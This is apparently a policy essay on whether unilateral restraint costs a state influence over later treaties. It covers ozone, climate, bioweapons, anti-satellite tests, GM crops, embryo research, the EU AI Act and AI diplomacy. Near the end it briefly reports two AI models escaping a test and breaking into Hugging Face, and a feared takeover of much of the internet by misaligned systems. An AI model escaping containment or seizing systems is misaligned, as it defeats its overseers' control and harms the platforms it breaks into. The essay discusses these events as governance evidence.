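These influences are hard to separate, but substitutes and trade probably did more than the American share of emissions, which had been larger in the 1970s without leading to a treaty. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs, and customers would pay that much only if governments restricted CFCs. The aerosol ban contributed indirectly by making CFCs less profitable, so DuPont had less to lose by replacing them. European producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough, and Maxwell and Briscoe give this suspicion as a reason the Europeans responded slowly.

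American companies also feared facing strict rules at home if the talks failed. Congress was considering bills to cut CFCs by 85 to 95 per cent, and environmental groups had sued to force further regulation. DeSombre (2000) argues in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that this prospect led American industry to support a treaty, because it wanted its foreign competitors to face the same limits. The United States gained leverage partly because it might pollute less and then shut out imports from countries that did not, whereas in Pethig's model a country gains leverage by threatening to pollute more.

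The evidence about the ozone hole probably mattered less to the negotiators than people now assume. Benedick recalls that most scientists still considered the hole an anomaly, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Maxwell and Briscoe think it still worked as a political trigger, because it drew press and public attention that a gradual decline in ozone would not have.

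Reagan's cabinet nearly abandoned the American position. The Interior Department and others opposed a 50 per cent cut and questioned the science. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) reports that the president's economic advisers then calculated that a freeze and an initial 20 per cent cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. A further 30 per cent cut would prevent another 79,000 deaths. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that a reversal would damage American credibility, and Reagan sided with him in June 1987.

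### What the Montreal Protocol contained

The main dispute in the final months was whether the treaty should limit production or consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports. The European Community wanted to limit only production. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official, explains in an oral history for ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that Europe exported about 40 per cent of what it made. Under a production limit, it could have supplied its own customers by exporting less, while importing countries went short. The United States wanted to limit consumption. Reinstein and a European colleague worked out over dinner that the treaty could limit both, and a Swedish delegate proposed this for them because their instructions did not allow them to.

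The protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1999 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. These terms were close to what Reagan had approved, but the United States did not win every point. It had asked that the treaty take effect only when countries with 90 per cent of CFC consumption had joined, which several allies opposed, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported. It eventually accepted a threshold of two-thirds.

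It also received no credit for acting early, because the cuts started from each country's 1986 level. Suppose two countries each used 100 tonnes of CFCs, including 60 in aerosols, and one banned aerosols before the talks. If a treaty required both to halve their current use, the country that acted early would go from 40 tonnes to 20 and have to find substitutes in refrigeration and foam. The other could go from 100 to 50 just by giving up most of its sprays. This is the hold-up problem Harstad describes, in which early investors end up with a heavier burden.

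The 1982 warning was right that the ban would make a later deal more expensive for the United States. It may also have been right about American influence in the first round of talks. By 1987, new science, DuPont's change of position and the prospect of trade restrictions had made the warning outdated. Without the ban, the United States could have offered in 1983 to give up its aerosols if Europe did the same, and might have got a treaty sooner. But DuPont might then have had a healthier CFC business and less interest in replacing CFCs.

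The United States kept nearly all its sources of influence, and its negotiators were present throughout the talks. It could have repealed its ban on CFC propellants, but few companies would have wanted to return to a more expensive propellant. The Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community joined the treaty early. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for their substitutes. By 1992, governments had decided that rich countries would eliminate the main CFCs by 1996.

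The countries' positions kept changing with their companies' products. American and European chemical firms first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone. DuPont invested in these, while its British competitor ICI moved faster to later substitutes that contained no chlorine. By the early 1990s, Falkner notes, most European governments wanted to phase out HCFCs early, and the United States was more reluctant. An AI company that had found a safer way to build powerful models might similarly lobby for a treaty that required it. However, no current method for making AI safer is as cheap and easy to adopt as butane was for spray cans.

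### Europe's climate targets, from Copenhagen to Paris

The EU tried to lead by example on climate change but did badly at first. In 2007 its leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered a 30 per cent cut if other rich countries made comparable efforts. This is the offer that Brandt and Nannerup thought might be a signal. The EU wrote the 20 per cent target into law in 2009, a few months before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol.

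The target was less demanding than it sounded. Reinstein, who later became the chief American climate negotiator, complained in ADST's oral history that Europe had a "windfall" in the 1990s. East German industry collapsed after reunification and Britain stopped burning much of its coal, but neither happened for the sake of the climate. Reinstein had argued against the Europeans for years, but the figures partly support him. By the end of 2009, helped by a deep recession, EU emissions were already about 17 per cent below their 1990 level.

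On the last day in Copenhagen, the Chinese delegation insisted on removing a 2050 target, even though it applied only to rich countries. That evening, in a smaller meeting with no European leader present, President Barack Obama settled the main outstanding points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The EU had wanted a binding treaty, but the Copenhagen Accord contained only voluntary pledges, and the conference "took note" of it without adopting it.

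Of the six cases, the EU's is the best evidence for the forfeiture claim. The EU was going to cut its emissions by 20 per cent with or without an agreement, so other states didn't have to offer anything in return. It could still offer to raise the cut to 30 per cent, but the extra reduction was only about as large as one year's growth in China's emissions. The United States and China had accepted no comparable limits, and an agreement without those two countries would have meant little. However, the EU might have had little influence even if it had promised nothing, because it produced only about an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide and wanted binding targets that both the United States and China rejected.

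The EU regained influence without abandoning its targets. In Durban in 2011, developing countries wanted rich ones to accept a second round of commitments under the Kyoto Protocol. The EU agreed on condition that every country start negotiating a new agreement, and small island states and many of the poorest countries supported the EU. Its new Kyoto target was the 20 per cent cut it had already made law. The EU won a concession by withholding its consent to an international commitment, even though it was going to make the cut anyway.

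In Paris in 2015, the EU worked with a "high ambition" coalition that included the Marshall Islands, dozens of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and eventually the United States. The Paris Agreement included several things the EU had wanted, such as a review of national plans every five years. But each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to achieve it. In the final hours, American diplomats had a "shall" in the article on rich countries' targets changed to "should". The EU was at the centre of these talks partly because it had stopped insisting on terms the United States and China would not accept. Almost every country joined, though the United States has since left twice, most recently in January 2026.

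### A weapon the United States could spare

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The United States kept a defensive research programme, and with it much of the expertise needed to resume weapons work. Nixon's advisers had told him that germs were unreliable on the battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that further American work might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore gave up very little and had a good reason to want every other country to renounce biological weapons too.

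Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons a few months before Nixon renounced them in November 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time, which the United States opposed because it intended to keep its own. In March 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty, and that August the two superpowers presented matching drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nixon's decision made it easier for American diplomats to argue for the ban, but the United States, as a superpower with a large chemical arsenal, would have had a strong say in any case.

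The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time it ratified the treaty, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme and hid much of it inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

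Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also secretly continuing biological weapons work. If he is right, American restraint did not convince some of the people it most needed to convince. Nixon's announcement was public, but outsiders could not check every laboratory that might have continued the work. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

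### A pledge on anti-satellite missiles

The United States, Russia (first as the Soviet Union), China, and India have each destroyed their own satellites with missiles. These tests leave debris that can damage other spacecraft for years. In November 2021, a Russian test produced more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track, and astronauts on the International Space Station had to take shelter.

In April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The pledge limited the government's own conduct, not that of companies. The United States could still keep and develop the missiles, and its forces could still practise on targets that leave no lasting debris. It also had more satellites than any other country, and so had the most to gain if others stopped testing.

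That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for an American-sponsored resolution that called on all states to make the same commitment. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. More than 35 countries have since made the pledge, but of them only the United States has ever destroyed a satellite in this way, and most of the others could not have done so when they made it.

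Chinese and Russian diplomats objected that the United States had already finished the tests it needed and was leaving its other space weapons untouched. They prefer their own draft treaty, which would ban weapons in orbit but not ground-based missiles. The resolution contained the language Washington wanted, but it is not binding and no treaty has followed, though it may make another test more embarrassing. An American limit on AI could have a similar result, with strong support from countries without frontier developers and none from China.

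### Europe's limits on modified crops

In the late 1990s, European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops, which many of their voters distrusted. They were then negotiating the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms. The EU and many developing countries wanted importers to be able to refuse these organisms as a precaution. The United States, Canada, Argentina and other large grain exporters wanted as few obstacles to trade as possible.

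The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, agreed in January 2000, was a compromise between the two sides. A country may refuse a genetically modified seed even if scientists are not certain that it does harm. But exporters do not need prior consent to ship modified grain for food, animal feed or processing, and their documents need only state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms. The United States could attend the talks only as an observer because it had never ratified the protocol's parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity. It still helped to win the exemption for grain, and it did not join the protocol afterwards.

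The protocol now has more than 170 members, including the EU, China and Brazil, but the United States, Canada and Argentina have never joined. In 2003 those three countries challenged the European moratorium at the World Trade Organization. The judges ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and they declined to take the protocol into account because not every country in the dispute had joined it. The EU had influenced the protocol's text but could not use it against the most important exporters.

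Europe's import market gave it more practical power. Farmers who hoped to sell to Europe had to consider European rules whatever their own governments had signed, and several African governments hesitated to allow modified crops partly for this reason. But the restraint was more expensive for industry than the aerosol ban had been. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stopped developing crops solely for the European market. Europe kept good plant scientists, but it could not have rebuilt a leading commercial industry just by changing the law. A long halt to AI development could drive companies away in the same way.

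### Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's limit on embryo research spread without any treaty. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. Parliament made the limit law in 1990 and created an authority to license the research.

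The law also protected the scientists it restricted. In 1985 members of Parliament had voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research altogether, though the bill ran out of time. The law's clear limit reassured enough members to let the research continue. British laboratories remained among the world's leaders, and in 2016 a team in London received the first licence from any national regulator to edit genes in human embryos.

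More than a dozen countries, including Canada, Australia and China, adopted the same limit in laws or guidelines. Britain had no large market to offer or withhold, but other governments copied the rule because it was simple, came with a published justification and did not hinder their scientists. Britain had less success with treaties. It never signed the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which forbids creating embryos for research, a practice British law allows. In 2005 it voted against a non-binding UN declaration that called for a ban on all human cloning, but the General Assembly adopted the declaration.

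For most of this time the limit stopped almost nobody, because scientists could not keep embryos alive for much longer than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the rule. Pressure to change it soon grew. In 2021 the main international society of stem-cell researchers dropped its blanket ban on going further, and in 2024 the British authority itself recommended a limit of 28 days. Other states might just as readily copy an AI law that does not yet stop anyone, but their commitment would be untested until their own companies neared its threshold.

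## Has the EU's AI law shaped rules elsewhere?

Other countries copied Britain's embryo rule without any pressure from Britain. The EU hoped its AI Act, which became law in 2024, would spread the same way and also through trade, since any company that wants European customers has to follow it. By December 2026, the act had enough of a record to compare with scholars' predictions.

### What the act requires of general-purpose models

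Most of the act deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of these models must document how they built them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model poses if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,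 which is over the European threshold but well under California's 10²⁶.

These duties apply to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it trained its model. The act requires disclosure and testing but does not limit how large a model anyone may train, so it is a much weaker unilateral constraint than a halt.

The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign it can show they comply with the act by following the Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Other companies must show compliance in another way. Schwab and colleagues point out that only official technical standards, not the Code, create a legal presumption that a company complies, and that no such standards exist yet for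 general-purpose models.

In July 2026 the EU amended the act for the first time, in a package known as the AI Omnibus. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the package for a broad pause. The table combines the Review's dates with those in the European Commission's *AI Act* and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Part of the act | Status in December 2026 |
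|---|---|
| Eight bans, such as the one on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | In force since December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, with a few months' grace for marking the output of older systems |
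| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed to August 2028 |

The Omnibus therefore left the duties on frontier developers in place but weakened the Code. Schwab and colleagues note that the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which would have applied it to companies that hadn't signed.

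Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Euronews called Brussels the world's top AI regulator (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

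The Commission has started by asking companies for information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Campaigners were urging it to be ready to go beyond such requests and to check what companies say about themselves.

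### What scholars expected

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She argued that the EU's rules spread through companies when five conditions hold:

1. The EU's market is too large for companies to give up.
2. The EU has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other governments.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to something mobile, such as capital.
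5. Companies find it cheaper to sell one version everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe.

Copying by other governments often follows, because companies that already meet the European standard would like their competitors at home to meet it too.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accuse Bradford of mistaking compliance for moral approval. They argue that companies such as Meta, which earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe, comply because breaking the rules would be expensive. Their warning against treating compliance as political support is fair, but the five conditions don't depend on companies approving of the rules.

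In August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied Bradford's theory to the draft act. They tentatively concluded that parts of the act would spread through both companies and foreign laws. They thought large American technology firms selling what the act calls high-risk systems were the most likely to apply the rules worldwide. They also expected the act to offer the first and most influential account of what building trustworthy AI means in practice.

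Nobody can yet check the prediction about high-risk systems, because the duties on those systems will not apply until December 2027. A company that spent money on complying early will not need to comply for at least another 16 months, and its competitors may conclude that it is better to wait. Siegmann and Anderljung were also writing three months before the release of ChatGPT, when the Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so they could discuss the part of the act that matters most for frontier AI only in outline.

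Bradford's conditions are easier to apply to that chapter. The market is large and the rules are stricter than most, but enforcement is the weakest point. Suppose a company has yearly revenue of $40 billion, a quarter of it from Europe. Leaving would cost it $10 billion in sales, while the largest possible fine is $1.2 billion, so it will stay. But if it sees only a one-in-ten chance of that fine, it has a financial reason to spend only up to $120 million on compliance. The large market keeps the company in Europe, but whether it follows the rules depends on how closely those 36 people can watch it and whether the Commission would take a popular model off the market.

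### Do companies follow the rules outside Europe?

Most of the leading American developers signed the Code. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. A year later the Commission's list had 21, including Anthropic and all the large companies Kroet named. TechInformed reported that no Chinese company had signed, and that Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach".

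Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act (Euronews, 2025). Signatories had a practical reason to accept it because they expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

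It is harder to find out whether the signatories treat customers outside the EU the same way. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing arguments. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can easily vary their AI compliance by country, because they can offer the same model everywhere but give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories will use the Code as a global baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market costs too much.

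Each argument seems right about different duties. If a developer trains its model to refuse to help with biological weapons, or uncovers a fault in tests before release, people in Nairobi and New York benefit as much as people in Brussels. But incident reports go to European officials, and no commercial pressure makes the company send copies to Kenyan officials. The act may therefore spread safer models more widely than knowledge about them.

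Even if models became safer, that would be weak evidence of European influence, because the companies' own safety policies came before the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies for managing catastrophic risks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The Code's safety chapter later turned much of this practice into written commitments to a regulator, which could make it harder for a company to abandon the practice under competitive pressure.

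Companies can also respond to strict rules by keeping products out of Europe. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that developers delayed or blocked 11 per cent of advanced model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The study attributed this to data-protection rules, not the AI Act. In June 2026 Apple said it would not offer its new Siri AI to iPhone users in the EU, but that dispute concerned the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Apple said the Commission had rejected its plan for a gradual launch, while the Commission said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*).

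These cases weaken Bradford's fourth and fifth conditions, though they do not show that the AI Act drives products away. European consumers cannot easily move, but a company can switch off a software feature in individual countries at little cost. A carmaker whose whole factory was designed around one engine would find it much harder to vary its product by country.

### What other governments have copied

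Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence about laws outside the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and in 19 jurisdictions without a frontier developer. They read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded every provision in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted who had to act, at what stage, and what legal force it had. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

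The study found 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions it covered had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. The gap between total and binding provisions was widest for evaluation, where 6 of 136 were binding. Japan and Kenya covered all four areas without any binding law.

The act's treatment of general-purpose models has hardly spread. Seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something like it, 15 of them by describing the technology or what it produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a measure of capability, such as computing power, and let officials designate a model. Governments that have borrowed from the act have mostly taken its older idea of classifying AI by how risky its use is.

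Several of the closest imitations of the EU's act are bills that have not passed. Chile's government closely modelled its bill on the act, according to one expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted. But universities, companies and civil society opposed the bill at hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also have bills that would impose duties on developers. If all four passed, the count of countries with similar laws would be much higher, but for now the bills are evidence of little more than that officials have read the act.

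In Africa, policies that borrow the act's wording can have different priorities. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, note that the African Union's 2024 strategy shares some language with the act but sorts risks differently. Its categories include harm to the environment and to African values, partly because foreign mining and oil companies have caused so much pollution. One of the Nigerian bills they examine requires risk assessments but does not adopt the act's levels of risk. They also cite critics who doubt that European rules suit countries with different economies and fewer people to enforce them.

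The comparison is a limited test of the Brussels effect. The researchers chose their jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and they built their categories partly from the act itself, which they acknowledge makes the EU look more complete. They also aimed to map rules, not trace their origins, and two countries with similar clauses may both have copied the OECD or the G7.

Their finding that only the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers also needs a qualification, because their detailed results count Article 30 of South Korea's law as a binding provision that applies to developers. The finding probably leaves out Article 30 because it only tells companies to try to have certain systems verified and certified before offering them.

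### South Korea's law beside Europe's and California's

South Korea's Framework Act on AI, which passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026, is the most advanced case of possible copying of the EU's law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a useful contrast because California hosts most of the leading American developers, while the EU and South Korea host none.

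| | EU AI Act | South Korea's Framework Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties above it | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for safety incidents, report to the ministry | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents |
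| Duties on sensitive uses | From December 2027 | Since January 2026 | None |
| Banned practices | Nine | None | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million (for models) | 30 million won (about $20,000) | $1 million per violation |

The Korean law resembles the EU's AI act in structure. Its "high-impact" uses, such as health care, hiring and loans, overlap heavily with the EU act's "high-risk" uses, and companies that offer them must manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic fakes. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, as foreign developers must in the EU.

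Korean legislators left out the EU law's most burdensome provisions. They adopted none of its bans and set a maximum fine that even a small company could easily pay. The government also promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. Schwab and colleagues add that the Korean law mentions no catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, while the European Code mentions both.

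Korean officials set the computing threshold at the figure in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, ten times higher than the EU's, so this part of the law did not come from the EU either. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which left South Korea, a US ally, with a threshold that no longer applied at the federal level in the United States. The higher threshold also suited South Korea because its companies were training smaller models than American companies were.

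South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's closely enough to partly support Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about foreign laws. But we can't attribute every similarity to the EU, because Korean legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission proposed its act. South Korea's duties on sensitive uses now apply, almost two years before the European ones they resemble. If Europe's delays continue, other governments may look to South Korea to see how such rules work.

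### Has California's law travelled further?

California's SB 53 has influenced lawmakers mainly inside the United States. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. SB 53 is newer than the EU's law, so it has had less time to be copied abroad. Korean law contains the same threshold as SB 53, but it probably comes from Biden's order.

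In practice, California's SB 53 may reach further than the EU's law because it requires companies to publish their safety frameworks. A company cannot limit this disclosure to California, since anyone in the world can read what it puts online. A European regulator may learn more about a model, but it keeps much of that information confidential.

California can also regulate developers because they are based there, not only because they sell there. SB 53 applies to Meta, which refused to sign the European Code, and would still apply if Meta stopped selling its models in Europe. To escape the law, a company would have to give up both its Californian headquarters and its customers in the state. The EU cannot gain this advantage by writing a better law, because it comes from hosting developers.

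But California gained this influence by requiring little of developers. SB 53 does not require approval before a model is released. Nor does it let officials order a developer to fix a model, a power the Commission has. Like the embryo rule, it spread to another state partly because the people it restricted found it acceptable. Congress could also override it, and California does not take part in treaty negotiations. California's experience is more useful as evidence of what the United States could achieve with a modest national law.

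### Is Europe losing influence because it lacks frontier companies?

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, thinks Europe's approach has faltered. In his view, European technology rules used to spread because few politicians elsewhere paid attention to them, but AI is now too important for politicians to ignore. The American government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter, so enforcing the act against American developers risks a political fight. Countries without such developers suffer the disruption from AI but get few of the gains. Leicht concludes that these countries should focus on how people use AI and stop trying to constrain its developers.

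The events of 2026 partly support Leicht. The EU postponed a large part of its act, and the American government objected to the Code. However, the postponed rules mostly cover uses of AI, which he considers the promising area, while the rules for frontier developers took effect on time. The EU also had a technical reason for the delay, since the standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

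Those who put more weight on market size can reply that developers need European revenue to pay for their data centres, and that most of them signed the Code even though their own government criticised it. None of the large American developers has left Europe over the act. If one did, most of its European customers could switch to Chinese models. The developer would lose their business and Europe would not be without AI for long, although depending on Chinese models would raise other concerns.

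Market size therefore seems to matter more than frontier capability for getting companies to accept modest duties, but capability would matter more if the EU wanted to slow AI development. A company will probably test its model if the EU requires this for access to its market, but it might leave that market if told to stop training anywhere in the world. The EU has never demanded that companies stop training, so its record doesn't show whether they would comply or leave.

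Regulation is also unlikely to have caused Europe's weakness in frontier AI. The act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, when the Americans were already far ahead. Mario Draghi pointed to older problems in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Europe attracted 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, against 52 per cent for the United States, and its companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Young companies also struggled to expand across borders within the EU. But Draghi also blamed regulation, including data-protection law, which has applied since 2018 and may have deterred some investment.

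The jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample offer a rough check on the claim that Europe lost a lead in frontier AI because of regulation. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, and Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the act. By July 2026 neither had a home-grown company that had trained a model above California's threshold. If light regulation were enough to produce frontier developers, Japan or Britain should probably have had one by then. The act might still make it harder for Europe to catch up.

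### Does copied text become influence over a treaty?

If many countries adopted European definitions and duties, the EU would find it easier to gather support for a treaty that used them. Those countries would already comply, so they would have to change little to join, and their companies would want foreign rivals to face the same rules. Companies' desire to see rivals bound by the same rules proved useful in the ozone talks.

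The copying has not gone far enough for this. Loss of control over AI is one of the dangers for which people most often propose an international limit. Schwab and colleagues found four different approaches to it:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about emergency shutdown.
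- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.
- The European Code commits developers not to proceed under certain conditions.

No two of these share a threshold or a trigger. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have not adopted the European approach either. China has written its own rules, and its requirements to label AI-generated content took effect almost a year before Europe's.

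The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty so far that lets us compare the EU's domestic law with an international text. The EU took part in negotiating it while finishing its own act. EU officials wanted the convention to cover private companies fully, but the United States and several other countries resisted, and the compromise lets each government choose how to deal with its private sector. The convention has no special duties for general-purpose models, so countries did not take on the EU's rules by signing it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the signatories had ratified it by March 2026.

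The EU's experience gives little support to the claim that restricting frontier AI at home costs a state its say in later international rules. The EU had no leading developer to restrain, so it gave up almost no frontier development, and it can relax its rules whenever its members agree, as it did in July 2026. It also kept its main source of influence, its market. That market gives it leverage over companies that want to sell there, but the governments negotiating the convention were not seeking access to it.

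## Who has had a say in AI diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Since the Council of Europe finished its convention in 2024, governments have discussed rules for AI mainly at a series of summits, at the United Nations, in a new organisation led by China, and in talks between Washington and Beijing. None of these has produced a binding limit on what developers may train. Different states have had a say in each, depending on who chose the subject, wrote the text and stayed away.

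| Forum | Who set the agenda | Who wrote the text | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | The hosts | The United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | India | The hosts | No major power |
| UN scientific panel, appointed February 2026 | UN members, in a 2024 agreement on digital policy | Diplomats from Spain and Costa Rica led the drafting | The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments |
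| UN dialogue, July 2026 | UN members, in the same agreement | Co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia | About 30 members sent no delegation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China | Probably China | The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and India |
| US–China talks, 2026 | The two governments | Each issued its own statement | Nobody else had a seat |

### The summits and the United Nations

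Britain hosted the first of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose the dangers of frontier AI as its subject. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. France later used the Paris summit to promote investment and wider access to AI, and India concentrated on economic development when it hosted.

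In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. China and dozens of other countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. A year later in New Delhi, the United States signed a voluntary declaration along with China and more than 80 other governments, though the head of the American delegation rejected global governance of AI in his speech.

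A country without a leading frontier developer can set a summit's agenda by hosting it, but it loses that power when the next host takes over. Britain put catastrophic risk on the agenda in 2023, but in 2025 it declined to sign a statement because it thought the text contained too little about security.

The United States has no veto in the UN General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 scientists to a new panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The scientists, two of whom are American, serve until February 2029 and may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy.

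The United States voted against the panel without changing it, but the panel cannot impose anything on American companies. Staying out may hurt the United States later. In the ozone talks, American agencies led the scientific assessment that other governments found hard to dispute. If states ever negotiate limits on AI, they may start from a UN assessment that the American government tried to stop.

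The United States attended the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. So did delegations from 162 other countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap, open models as a public good that could reduce inequality (TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs, which no government had to accept. Its recurring themes were unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation.

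### One company goes first

The most prominent proposal of the autumn came from a company. In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned systems might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

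1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. The evaluators check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
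3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

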